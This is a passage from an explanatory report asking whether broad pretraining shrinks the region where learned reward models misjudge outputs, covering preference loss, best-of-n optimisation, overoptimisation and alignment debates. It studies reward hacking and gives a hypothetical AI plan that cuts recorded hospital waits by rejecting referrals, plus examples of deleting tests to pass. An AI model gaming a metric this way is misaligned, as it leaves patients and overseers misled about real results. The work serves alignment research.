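# Does broad pretraining shrink the off-distribution region of learned reward models?

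## Reward models and what counts as off their distribution

A reward model is a machine-learning model that predicts, as a single number, how much people would like an output of another AI system, usually a piece of text. Developers of language models use it as a stand-in for human raters, because reinforcement learning requires scoring a very large number of a chatbot's answers, and people are too slow and expensive to score them all. People rate a limited sample, and developers train a reward model on those ratings and use its scores to train the chatbot. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

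A reward model can stand in for human raters only where its predictions are accurate. Training pushes the chatbot towards whatever scores highly, including outputs unlike those that people rated, and the scores for such outputs may be wrong. Most reward models for text start as large language models pretrained on an enormous amount of human writing, and researchers disagree about how much this pretraining helps. Some expect it to let the reward model apply human concepts to unfamiliar cases, even plans that no rater considered, while others expect that strong enough optimisation will still find outputs that the reward model overrates.

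### How a reward model is made

The starting point is a base model, a neural network that has learned to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a huge collection of text. In *RLHF Deciphered*, Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) write the objective as minimising the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the token that came next. This objective doesn't measure quality, so a rude or false sentence counts as much as a helpful one. Chaudhari and colleagues write that the resulting models have a great deal of common sense but a shallow understanding of what people want from them.

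Developers usually fine-tune the base model on example answers before adding a scalar head. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this head as a small linear layer that turns the network's internal state at the last token into one number. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) points out that the standard recipe discards the outputs at all earlier tokens, so the score depends only on the last token's output, however long the response is. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, built their reward models this way from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

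The new head learns from preference data. Each item contains a prompt, two responses and a label marking the preferred one. The labels come from human annotators, an instructed language model, or both. Comparisons are easier to give than absolute marks, and ranking nine responses to one prompt yields 36 pairs. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training recipe became the field's template, used about 33,000 prompts for this stage.

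A formula from statistics, the Bradley-Terry model, connects scores to preferences. If the reward model gives responses A and B to the same prompt the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that people prefer A is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z).

The loss for a labelled pair is −log of the probability that the formula gives to the response people chose. Suppose a prompt asks for a summary of a news article, an annotator prefers summary A, and the reward model scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss across all pairs. The push on a pair's score difference is proportional to 1 minus the predicted probability, so it is 0.73 with the swapped scores and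 0.27 with the original ones.

The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would have given the same loss as 1.5 and 0.5. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) note in *Helping or Herding?* that one can add a separate constant to the scores for each prompt without changing the fit. A score is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other answers to the same prompt, and any definition of a reward model's "error" has to account for this.

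Reward models are usually fine-tuned with a single pass through the preference data, because further passes tend to overfit, and this leaves a lot undecided. Chaudhari and colleagues observe that many different scoring functions fit the same labelled examples perfectly, and that almost all of them give wrong scores elsewhere. Something other than the labels has to select among these functions, and the base model is an obvious candidate. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) gives direct evidence of its influence. Reward models trained on different base models, with the same source and quantity of preference data, still differed systematically in the values their scores favoured. Existing reward models also differed in this way depending on whether they were built on Llama or Gemma, the open model families of Meta and Google. Pretraining therefore shapes scores where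 the labels don't determine them, but this doesn't show that it shapes them correctly, and where two base models lead to opposite rankings, at least one ranking is wrong.

A language model can also act as a judge, scoring responses without a scalar head. A developer gives it written instructions, the prompt and one or two responses, and it answers in text, often with an explanation followed by a verdict. *GRAM* (2025) describes a variant in which the score is the probability that the model assigns to the token naming one of the responses. Some judges are trained specifically for judging and others are not. Untrained judges have no preference data of their own, so any skill they have comes from pretraining and general fine-tuning, which makes them the purest test of the optimists' idea. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that generative reward models tend to score below scalar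 ones on the usual benchmarks, though some newer comparisons, including one on agents' plans described below, find the best of each roughly equal.

### Two ways of optimising against the score

The policy is the model whose outputs the reward model scores. The simplest way to get higher-scoring outputs from it leaves its weights alone: draw n outputs for a prompt and keep the one with the highest score. This is best-of-n. It changes the distribution of outputs, and the usual measure of the change is the KL divergence, the average over the new policy's outputs of log(new probability ÷ old probability). With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For best-of-n the standard formula is

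KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

To derive the formula, we place every possible output on a scale from 0 to 1, according to the share of the starting policy's outputs that score no higher. A single draw is uniformly distributed on this scale. The best of n draws has density n·u^(n−1) at point u, and averaging the logarithm of that density over the best-of-n outputs gives the formula. The result is 0.19 nats for two draws, 1.84 for sixteen, 5.9 for a thousand, and 10 for 60,000, the largest number that Gao and colleagues tried.

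Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound, though many papers had treated it as exact. In their counterexample, a policy has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Its true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when n² times the probability of the most likely output is much smaller than 1. Free-form text of some length tends to meet this condition, unlike yes-or-no answers.

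The formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling does not include the reward model, so choosing the best of a thousand samples moves the policy equally far whether the scores are perfect or worthless. KL divergence measures distance from the starting policy, but it does not show whether the new policy produces outputs that the reward model scores wrongly.

Reinforcement learning instead changes the policy's weights. Over many rounds, the policy generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drift, so the objective is the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy. Beirami and colleagues give the known solution, in which the ideal policy multiplies the starting probability of each output y by e^(r(y)/β), where r(y) is its score, and rescales. Actual training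 only approximates this solution, but it makes the effect of a scoring error easy to calculate. With β = 0.5, overrating an output by 2 points makes it e^4 (about 55) times as likely, relative to the other outputs, as a correct score would have. Best-of-n is more limited in one respect, because it can never make an output more than n times as likely as before.

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation, and they advise against using KL to compare the two methods. A figure such as "10 nats" is therefore clear only when the method is also named.

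### Three distributions

The distribution in "off distribution" could be that of the pretraining text, the preference data, or the optimised policy's outputs.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, analyse how a reward model's fit changes as the policy is trained. In the standard procedure, annotators compare responses from the starting policy, and the reward model is fitted to those comparisons. After the first update, the policy produces a somewhat different mix of responses, which different reward model weights would generally fit better. Similarly, a straight line fitted to one part of a curve fits poorly when extended to the next. More labels for the original responses do not help, and Ackermann and colleagues show that the gap can persist even with unlimited data. Their argument assumes that no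 setting of the weights reproduces human judgement exactly. If one did, it would be the best fit everywhere, and with unlimited data the shift would do no harm. A large pretrained model might come closer to reproducing human judgement than a small one, which is one way to state the optimists' hope in statistical terms.

The preference data and the policy's outputs may differ before optimisation begins. Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models for a chat assistant on a public dataset whose responses came from a 52-billion-parameter model, then used them to optimise a different, instruction-tuned model from Google. They note that preference data generally does not come from the policy being trained. When it doesn't, a KL penalty still keeps the policy near its starting point, but that point may not be near the data.

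*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical paper, uses the term "reward-model generalisation gap" for the difference between how well the model predicts preferences on its training distribution and on the optimised policy's outputs. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026), also theoretical, bounds the damage using the reward model's error on its training data and a coverage coefficient for the mismatch between that data and the policy's outputs. More labels can reduce the training error, and labels collected closer to the policy's current outputs can reduce the mismatch.

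Neither the gap nor the coefficient directly reflects the pretraining text, and an input can be foreign to the preference data but familiar from pretraining. The clearest example is language. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on preferences in one language and used them, unchanged, to optimise policies that write in another, for summarisation and open-ended dialogue. Human raters preferred the optimised policies to the unoptimised ones, on more than 70% of test items in the best settings. Sometimes a reward model from a different language even gave a better policy than one from the same language. *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (2024) reports a similar result on a translated benchmark, where reward models trained on English preference data scored higher on average than those trained on data in the target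 language.

These successes came on inputs with no precedent in the labels, and they are hard to explain except by what the base model had learned of the other languages. But the inputs were only mildly novel, because a good summary in one language is a good summary in another and only the wording changes. An optimised policy may depart from the preference data in ways that are harder to judge, through lengths, formats or loopholes that were rare in the comparisons, and some of its output may not resemble anything in the pretraining text either.

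### The off-distribution region

Chaudhari and colleagues call an input out-of-distribution when it lies outside the feedback data. By that definition, almost every input is out-of-distribution. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the size they cite for one model, allows about 10^450 different outputs of a hundred tokens, and annotators can label only a negligible fraction of them. The definition would also settle this report's question in advance, because pretraining doesn't change the preference data and so could not shrink a region that depends only on that data.

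Engineers of safety-critical vision systems have faced the same difficulty. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) shows that a classifier can be right about an unusual image and wrong about an ordinary one. A monitor that rejects every novel input therefore discards many correct answers. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024), which discusses aircraft approaching a runway, calls "out-of-distribution" a misnomer for many applications and proposes separating inputs by whether the model's predictions for them are reliable.

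In this report, a reward model's off-distribution region contains the inputs that are unlike those in its preference data and on which the size of its error exceeds a stated tolerance. A correctly scored summary in an unfamiliar language is therefore outside the region. The error on an output y to prompt x is r(x, y) − r*(x, y), where r is the reward model's score and r* is the true score, meaning the one the people concerned would give or, in an experiment, the gold reward. Each prompt's scores carry an arbitrary constant, so before taking the difference we shift both scores to make the starting policy's outputs to that prompt average zero, and put them on a common scale. Gao and colleagues do much the same, but they use one shift per reward model and scale the gold scores to unit variance.

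Keeping novelty in the definition also excludes the many mistakes that reward models make on familiar material. The 3-billion-parameter reward models of Eisenstein and colleagues agreed with human labels on about 71% of held-out summary pairs and 69% of held-out dialogue pairs, all from the same source as their training data. Some of the shortfall may reflect disagreement among the annotators, and some may reflect shortcuts learned from the data, such as treating length as a sign of quality. The natural remedy for such errors is better labels, whereas the claim about broad pretraining concerns inputs that have no labels.

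The direction of a reward model's error matters as well as its size, because underrating an excellent answer makes the policy miss an improvement, while overrating a bad one makes optimisation favour it. The size of the off-distribution region depends on how inputs are weighted. Counting all possible strings equally is useless, since nearly all of them are gibberish that no policy would write. Weighting inputs by how often the starting policy produces them is more sensible, but optimisation then shifts the weights towards whatever the reward model overrates, so a region that contains a millionth of the starting policy's outputs can contain most of the optimised policy's.

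### Three claims in one

"Pretraining shrinks the off-distribution region" can mean at least three things:

- Pretraining lowers the average error on unfamiliar inputs.
- Pretraining delays overoptimisation, the point past which further optimisation raises the score while true quality falls, a pattern that Gao and colleagues charted.
- Pretraining leaves no badly judged input that scores high.

A reward model with very low average error can still fail completely under enough optimisation. In a made-up example, one reward model is wrong by half a standard deviation on every output. Another is exactly right on all outputs except one in a million, which it overrates by ten standard deviations, enough to outscore everything else. The second model's average error is 50,000 times smaller. Best-of-16 sampling with the second model selects an overrated output about once in 60,000 prompts, which nobody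 would notice. Best-of-a-million selects one on 63% of prompts, and best-of-five-million on more than 99%. How much optimisation it takes for the model to fail depends on how rare the error is under the starting policy.

The converse does hold. If no badly misjudged output scores high, then the top-scoring output is good to within the tolerance, and no amount of optimisation can do worse than that. But this condition covers every possible output, so a thousand successful tests cannot establish it, while a single counterexample refutes it. A benchmark can estimate average error, and an experimenter can plot the onset of overoptimisation, provided that a trustworthy gold reward is available. Writers on both sides sometimes use evidence about averages to support claims about every output, or the reverse.

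Most experiments have a reward model score one short text response to one prompt, but the optimists and sceptics disagree about plans, which run over many steps and whose merit depends largely on what would happen if someone carried them out. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, reviewed the existing benchmarks and found that most compare single responses. They built one that compares whole trajectories of software agents. A trajectory consists of the agent's messages, its calls to outside tools, and what the tools returned, over 2 to 64 turns. Each of the benchmark's 1,171 pairs contains a sound trajectory and a flawed one of similar length and style.

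The best judge reached 70.0% accuracy and the best scalar reward model 69.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy fell steeply on the longest inputs, where several evaluators did worse than chance. Judges tended to favour agents that made needless tool calls and to reward completing a plan that the user had since changed. These figures do not give an error rate for ordinary plans, because Wang and colleagues chose flawed trajectories that were hard to tell from good ones, and the judges were mostly models from 2025 or earlier. The task was also easier in one respect than the case in dispute, a plan that nobody has yet carried out, because the evaluators could read what the tools had returned.

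## The case that pretraining already covers novel plans

People often judge plans that nobody has tried. A doctor who reads a new scheme for running a clinic can usually tell whether patients would suffer under it. Those who expect pretraining to help believe that a reward model can do something similar. Their argument combines points from several writers and has four premises:

1. Human writing contains ample evidence of what people value.
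2. A model that learns to predict this writing also learns the concepts behind it, such as harm and fairness.
3. Preference data therefore doesn't have to teach these concepts. It only has to point to the ones that the score should depend on, and a small amount is enough.
4. A novel plan is a new combination of familiar concepts, so a model that has the concepts can judge the plan.

### A plan to shorten hospital waits

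Suppose a hospital's managers ask an AI system for a plan to cut the recorded waiting time, which runs from the day the hospital registers a referral to the day a specialist sees the patient. Each month, family doctors send 1,000 referrals and the specialists see 800 patients. 4,000 people are on the waiting list, so a new patient waits about five months.

The AI system proposes that the hospital return every referral unless it includes a recent scan and a long form. Accepted referrals fall to 700 a month, and after a year the list is down to 2,800, a wait of three and a half months. Under the old rules, the list would have grown to 6,400, a wait of eight months. But the specialists have seen no more patients than before, and 3,600 referrals the old rules would have accepted never reached the list.

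Suppose also that the reward model's preference data contains nothing about hospitals. Its base model was still trained on a lot of text about referrals, so it can infer that a patient whose referral is returned has no appointment and may stay ill without appearing in the statistics. The pretraining text also covered schools that removed weak pupils before an exam and police forces that left crimes unrecorded, so the model probably has some concept of improving a figure without improving what the figure measures.

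The preference data could link this concept to the score through examples from other fields. In one pair, a user might ask for help with a program that fails its tests. One response repairs the program, the other deletes the tests, and the annotator prefers the repair. Fine-tuning on such pairs might teach the reward model to lower the score of any response that satisfies the wording of a request but defeats its purpose. It would then lower the score of the referral plan, but not of a plan to open evening clinics.

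The example also shows a weakness in the premise about familiar concepts. Some referrals are unnecessary, and if 280 of the 300 that disappear each month were for patients who didn't need a specialist, the plan might be a good one. The concepts would be the same if most of those patients did need a specialist, and only the quantities would differ. A reward model that recognises the pattern of a gamed statistic would mark down the plan in both cases, even if it was good in the first.

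A plan's wording can also hide its effects. The AI system might have called its rule a "referral quality standard" and written mostly about better-prepared appointments. The reward model would then have had to predict what family doctors and patients would do, which takes knowledge of how hospitals work as well as what people value.

### Why prediction might teach values

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth gives the fullest defence of the premise that pretraining learns human values. He first acknowledges that predictive power alone doesn't make values available for use. A perfect simulation of every molecule in a forest would predict everything about the forest, but nothing in it would correspond to "tree" in any simple way. Someone who wanted to use the concept would still have to find it among the molecules. The same holds for human values in a molecular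 simulation of people.

In neural networks, unlike in such a simulation, researchers do find simple representations of trees, sometimes in a single neuron. Wentworth explains this by saying that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a concept that summarises the information about an object that is relevant to things far away from it. The exact position of a molecule in the trunk makes no difference to a distant observer, because random motion in the air between them hides its effect. A network with limited capacity can't track every molecule, so it predicts better if it keeps the summary and drops the rest. Many different networks should therefore learn the same concepts.

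Wentworth considers "human" a natural abstraction too, and suggests that humans have values in roughly the way trees have branching patterns. He gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple representation of human values.

In the comments he narrowed this claim. He is confident that the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people, are natural abstractions, but much less confident about the values themselves, which vary more between cultures than the idea of a tree does. In the hospital example, his argument gives good reason to expect a model to have the concepts of a patient, a referral and a wait, but less reason to expect it to make the right trade-off between shorter waits for those on the list and no treatment for those kept off it.

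One reviewer of the essay thought that a model trained on language could learn about values by seeing people use the words, without needing natural abstractions. But the reviewer also called values in this everyday sense a mess of contradictions, and expected a system that maximised them to produce displays of virtue and little real improvement. This is a problem for the premise that human writing contains ample evidence about values, because writing records what people say they value, which often differs from what they choose and from what they are later glad to have chosen.

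How much the contradictions in human writing matter depends on the plan. Hardly anyone defends leaving sick people untreated to improve a statistic, so the writing a base model learns from is mostly consistent about such a plan. Writers disagree about plans that set the interests of people alive now against those of later generations, so there is no settled verdict for a base model to learn.

### How few labels could be enough

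The same reviewer illustrated the premise about small amounts of preference data by describing a stranger who shares no language with you and points at two power outlets in turn. You conclude that the stranger means power outlets rather than places to avoid touching with a screwdriver, although both descriptions fit. Two examples are enough to pick out the concept because you already have it.

Another reviewer restated the idea in terms of learning theory. The number of labels needed depends on how long a description of the correct rule must be, and the description is shorter when it can use concepts that the model has already learned. A standard result shows the size of the effect. Suppose a learner chooses any rule that fits all its labelled examples from a set of N candidates, one of which is exactly right. To have an error rate below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it needs at most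 about

(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε

examples. If describing the rule from scratch takes 1,000 bits, N is 2^1000, and with ε and δ both at 0.05 the formula gives about 13,900 examples. If ten bits are enough to pick the rule out from concepts the model already has, N is 1,024 and the formula gives about 200.

The result applies only to new examples from the same distribution as the labelled ones, and a hospital plan falls outside that distribution. Two of the 1,024 rules could agree on nearly all the familiar pairs and still disagree about the referral plan. Optimists must therefore also assume that fine-tuning picks out the concept people intended rather than another that fits the labels equally well.

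Wentworth also worried that any process for collecting data on what people want measures something slightly different from what they want, and that a good enough learner will model the process itself. He hoped the data would be good enough to point to human values but too noisy to reveal how the labels were produced. He acknowledged that there may be no level of data quality that meets both conditions.

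For a reward model, the main rival to the concept "good" is "pleases an annotator who reads quickly". Broad pretraining teaches this concept too, because human writing contains plenty of evidence about what impresses hurried readers. Suppose "good" matches the annotators' labels on 90% of pairs and "pleases a hurried reader" matches them on 92%. The two concepts disagree on 4% of pairs, and on those the labels match the second concept three times out of four. Among 100 pairs, that is a split of three to one, which could easily be chance. Among 10,000 pairs, it is 300 to 100, and a learner that fits the labels as well as it can will learn the wrong concept. Collecting more labels from the same annotators makes this outcome more likely, while using slower and better-informed annotators makes it less likely.

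Wentworth put the chance of success by this route at 10–20% if pretraining produces a simple representation of human values, and at about 10% overall. Success here means an AI system that ends up pursuing human values itself, which is harder than scoring plans accurately, so these estimates can't be used as the odds that a reward model will judge a novel plan correctly.

### Whether judging is easier than acting

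In 2024, the AI researcher Beren Millidge concluded that AI systems' values probably carry over to new situations better than their abilities do. A common argument for pessimism holds the opposite, that as AI systems improve, their abilities will carry over better than their values. Millidge reached his conclusion after coming across a conjecture in a paper on RLHF that reward models usually generalise better than policies. He gave five reasons for his conclusion.

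Adding a scalar head is often enough to turn a language model into a usable reward model, and developers spend far less effort on the reward model than on the policy. Language models also seem to tell ethical from unethical situations about as well as people do. This is good evidence that values are easy to read out of a pretrained network. But the head depends on what the large network computes, and its success on familiar responses doesn't establish how it scores unfamiliar ones.

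Millidge also observed that a judge can be cautious by treating anything it is uncertain about as bad, whereas an agent has to explore to get anything done. This caution helps only if the judge is uncertain about the cases it would otherwise get wrong.

His third reason was an analogy with complexity theory, where checking a proof is generally easier than finding one. He thought people can likewise tell whether a described situation would be good much more easily than they can bring it about. The analogy fits finished outcomes better than plans. A proof contains everything needed to check it, while the referral plan lists only what the hospital should do, so the evaluator has to work out the consequences. It is harder to see that the plan will make 3,600 referrals go missing than to judge whether that would be good.

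Millidge's last two reasons concern people. The first is that most human problems come from not knowing what one wants or being unable to get it, and few come from mistaking a bad situation for a good one. The second is that young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they are good at getting it. The second reason is weaker than it looks, because a child's own wants set the standard for that child, whereas a reward model has to match the wants of other people. As for the first, adults do mistake bad situations for good ones when somebody profits from the mistake, as happens in investment fraud.

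Millidge conceded that a reward model may keep adversarial modes, which are inputs that it badly overrates and that a policy could find by optimising directly against it. He thought this could happen when the policy is unrestrained and differs greatly from the reward model in representational power, as he said is typical of current systems. His five reasons therefore support the claim that pretraining lowers the average error on unfamiliar inputs, but they don't show that it removes every input the reward model badly overrates.

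### Barnett's argument and the replies

Matthew Barnett (2023) made the most contested version of the optimists' case in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. He argued against writers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had long warned that advanced AI would be hard to align. MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had illustrated the difficulty with a story about someone who wishes to get their mother out of a burning building, and a genie who grants the wish by throwing her out. Stating everything the wisher cares about seemed hopelessly complicated.

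Barnett distinguished between an AI system that understands human values and a function that people can use to find out how good any outcome is. A system that understands human values might not provide such a function, since it could lie or stay silent. But GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, answered ethical questions sensibly and usually did what users meant, not just what they literally said. Barnett concluded that GPT-4 was on the way to providing a function that judges outcomes about as well as humans do. He did not claim that it cared about human values.

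GPT-4 used in this way is a judge, and its answers are evidence for the optimists' premises. But pretraining may not be the only reason its answers were good, because OpenAI had also fine-tuned GPT-4 on human feedback, which could have included labels on similar questions.

In the comments on Barnett's post, Yudkowsky replied that at no point since 1996 had he thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what a human would approve of. He thought the hard part was getting the right content into an AI's preferences rather than its predictions. Barnett answered that he had never accused MIRI of expecting AI to misunderstand people, and that he was writing about the usable function. A year later, he stood by the post's content but blamed his own careless wording for much of the confusion.

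Another participant reduced Barnett's point to a short instruction for a computer, "call GPT and ask it what's good". An opponent replied that telling the computer to "dial a random phone number" and ask whoever answers takes just as few words, and that nobody thinks that solves alignment. Barnett's defenders answered that a person on the phone would be slow and wouldn't know the context, whereas a language model can be part of the system that makes the plan and use everything the system knows about the plan.

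Most of this dispute concerns the motives of a powerful AI system, but a reward model only needs to predict human verdicts. Yudkowsky considers this easy for a superintelligence, so he concedes little about current reward models. One participant who was sympathetic to using language models' knowledge of values wrote that it remained open how well this knowledge carries over to unfamiliar contexts, and that almost nobody was discussing the question. A reward model's verdict on the hospital plan depends on the answer. Even a reward model that met Barnett's standard could get the plan wrong, since a judge as good as an average human will sometimes approve a cleverly worded referral plan.

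The philosopher Joe Carlsmith took up part of the optimists' case in 2025, pointing out that natural selection couldn't have made animals want genetic fitness directly, because they had no concept of it. AI systems pretrained on human writing already have concepts such as goodness when further training shapes their preferences. Carlsmith also argued that strange behaviour on some unfamiliar inputs needn't lead to disaster, because the outcome depends on the inputs and the behaviour. For a reward model, this means errors are harmless if no policy ever produces the outputs it scores wrongly.

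In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* (2025), Carlsmith says that if AI systems are smarter than humans and have alien drives, it is extremely dangerous to rely on them to turn down chances to seize power. He is still more optimistic than Yudkowsky that this would work.

### From having a concept to scoring by it

A reward model starts as a copy of the pretrained model. In the discussion of Barnett's post, Stephen McAleese reasoned that it should therefore contain all of that model's knowledge. But even if pretraining has taught the base model everything the optimists hope for, the reward model can contain knowledge that has no influence on its score.

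The influence might be missing because, as one of Barnett's critics wrote in the same discussion, reality "bites back" against false beliefs but not against wrong preferences. A base model that misrepresents how referrals work will predict badly whenever a text depends on them, so pretraining corrects the error. If a reward model ignores harm to patients, training corrects it only if some labelled pair exposes the mistake. Another participant objected that developers can make training correct wrong preferences too, by including enough examples of the right ones. They can do so for the situations they think of, but a novel plan is by definition a situation they didn't label.

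A made-up example shows how the gap can arise. Suppose the base model represents three features of a response: whether it improves the number the user asked about, whether it harms the people that number is about, and whether it reads well. Each reward model's score is a weighted sum of the three. Reward model A weights them 1, −3 and 0.5, while reward model B weights them 1, 0 and 3.5, so harm doesn't affect B's score.

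Now suppose that in every labelled pair one response is harmful and badly written and the other is harmless and well written, and that the two improve the figure equally. Both reward models score the harmless response 3.5 points higher. They give the annotators' choice the same probability, 97%, and have exactly the same loss, so neither the training data nor a held-out sample of it can tell them apart. The two hospital plans can:

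| Plan | Improves the figure | Harms patients | Reads well | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder referrals | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1.5 | 4.5 |
| Evening clinics | 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 3.4 |

Reward model A ranks the referral plan below the alternative, as the optimists expect. B ranks it above, although both have the same base model and the same concept of harm. B learned to rely on good writing because good writing and harmlessness always went together in its preference data. Real fine-tuning changes the whole network, not just the last layer, and features are rarely so cleanly separated. But the same ambiguity can arise whenever two features are correlated in the labelled pairs.

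Optimists can answer that varied preference data would remove the ambiguity. If annotators also compared a harmful response with an equally well-written harmless one, A would give their choice a probability of 95%, for a loss of 0.05, while B would give it 50%, for a loss of 0.69. Training would then push B towards A, and because the base model already has the concept of harm, a modest number of such pairs from any field might be enough. On this view, how much pretraining helps a reward model judge a novel plan depends on whether the preference data separates the concepts that the plan brings into conflict. Researchers can test whether the data separated them by changing only one feature of a response and checking whether the score changes.

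## The case that optimisation finds the errors that remain

Sceptics can accept most of what optimists say about pretraining, because their argument requires only that the reward model still overrates a few outputs. Optimisation favours outputs with high scores, and an output can score high because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Sceptics conclude that a reward model with excellent average accuracy can still be badly wrong about the output that optimisation selects.

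The premise that reward models overrate some outputs is hard to deny. A reward model learns from a finite number of comparisons, and an optimist who denied the premise would have to claim that the model overrates no possible output by more than the tolerance.

Selecting the highest-scoring output favours overrated outputs, because a score is the true quality plus an error. Among equally good outputs, the most overrated one scores highest. Underrated outputs don't balance this out, because they aren't selected. Selection also favours quality, and how much it favours each depends on whether quality or error varies more among the candidates.

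The conclusion needs a qualification, because average accuracy does limit the error on the selected output. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, start from the reward model's mean squared error over the starting policy's outputs. Best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely as before, so it can multiply the mean squared error by at most n. The average size of the error on the selected output is therefore at most

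√(n × mean squared error).

For a reward model whose root-mean-square error is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the limit is 0.04 for best-of-16 and 0.1 for best-of-100. For best-of-10,000 it is 1, the whole scale, so the limit guarantees nothing.

Huang and colleagues also prove that the limit can't be improved much in general. For any small error and any n above a constant, they construct a case in which best-of-n falls short of a better policy by about this amount, up to logarithmic factors. These are worst cases, and the errors in real reward models may be distributed in less harmful ways. In one of their experiments, best-of-8,192 made a small language model worse at school mathematics when used with the smallest of four reward models, but better with the other three.

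### What a smaller region buys

The next illustration extends the earlier made-up example of a rare error, again with invented numbers. Suppose that one in every 10,000 of the starting policy's outputs is bad and yet outscores every good one. Best-of-n then goes wrong whenever at least one of the n draws is bad. If p is the share of bad outputs, the probability of this is

1 − (1 − p)^n, or about 1 − e^(−np) when p is small.

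If one output in 10,000 is bad, best-of-10,000 sampling has a 63% chance of drawing at least one bad output, at a KL divergence of 8.2 nats. If broader pretraining made bad outputs 100 times rarer, best-of-1,000,000 sampling would have the same chance, at 12.8 nats.

| Share of outputs that are bad | Draws for a 63% chance of selecting one | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 8.2 |
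| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 12.8 |
| 1 in 100,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 17.4 |

Shrinking the region a hundredfold adds about 4.6 nats (the natural logarithm of 100) to the divergence at which optimisation reaches it. The divergences here are upper bounds, because they come from the standard formula, which Beirami and colleagues showed gives an upper bound.

How much 4.6 nats matters depends on the optimisation method. For best-of-n, it means 100 times as many draws and roughly 100 times the compute, which is an obstacle. A developer who stays at best-of-16 also gets the full benefit of the smaller region, since bad outputs are selected about 100 times less often in the second row than in the first.

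Reinforcement learning may cover the distance with less extra computation. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. At that rate, going from 8.2 to 12.8 nats takes only about 25% more steps. The comparison is loose, because a policy can drift a long way without getting any closer to the bad outputs. But a policy can also move towards them directly. If it raised the share of bad outputs to 63% without changing the relative probabilities of the others, it would need only 5.2 nats in the first row and 8.1 in the second, so the hundredfold reduction would raise the required divergence by 2.9 nats.

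The weakest assumption in this argument is that every bad output outscores every good one. As n grows, the highest score among the good candidates rises too. If their scores follow a normal distribution, the top score averages about 3.9 standard deviations above the mean among 10,000 candidates and about 4.9 among a million. A bad output has to beat the best good one to be selected. If pretraining made the remaining errors smaller as well as rarer, bad outputs might never be selected, however many samples the developer drew.

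The calculation also assumes that bad outputs are equally common on every prompt. If they made up 1% of the outputs on one prompt in a hundred and didn't occur elsewhere, their overall share would still be one in 10,000. Best-of-10,000 would then go wrong on only 1% of prompts.

Finally, nobody has measured the factor of 100. An optimist who thinks that pretraining shrinks the region ten-billion-fold can claim 23 nats of resistance. But resistance grows only with the logarithm of the reduction, so a modest gain requires an enormous reduction in the region. Optimists therefore have a stronger case if they argue that pretraining limits the size of errors, rather than that it makes them rare.

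### Noise and extremes

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Gao and colleagues discuss their results using David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's taxonomy of several ways this happens. Pretraining does not affect them all in the same way.

Regressional Goodhart is the effect of noise. If a score is the true quality plus independent noise, the outputs with the highest scores tend to have lucky noise, and their quality is lower than their scores suggest. When quality and noise both follow normal distributions with mean zero, the expected quality of an output with score s is

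s × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)).

If the noise has a quarter of the variance of quality, outputs that score 5 have an average quality of 4, and outputs that score 10 have an average quality of 8. Average quality is lower than the score, but it still rises as the score rises. Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward rise and then fall, so this kind of noise can't be the whole explanation.

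Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relationship that held in familiar cases breaks down in extreme ones. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. Suppose longer answers were always better in the preference data, so the reward model learned to score them higher. At some length beyond those in the data, more text stops improving the answer but still raises the score, so optimisation keeps making answers longer for no benefit. Gao and colleagues treat off-distribution failures as an instance of extremal Goodhart, which they expect to account for most of the fall in their experiments.

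Wider pretraining could plausibly reduce extremal errors. A base model has been trained on rambling answers and readers' complaints about them, so it has evidence about long answers that the preference data lacks. Fine-tuning still has to make the score depend on that evidence. Pretraining could also remove some noise, such as errors from misreading a double negative, but not mislabelling by tired annotators.

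Gao and colleagues' experiments loosely fit this picture. The coefficient they link to extremal errors shrank steadily as reward models got larger, which they interpret as greater robustness. But their reward models differed in size, and training a larger network on the same text does not make its pretraining broader.

### When the errors have heavy tails

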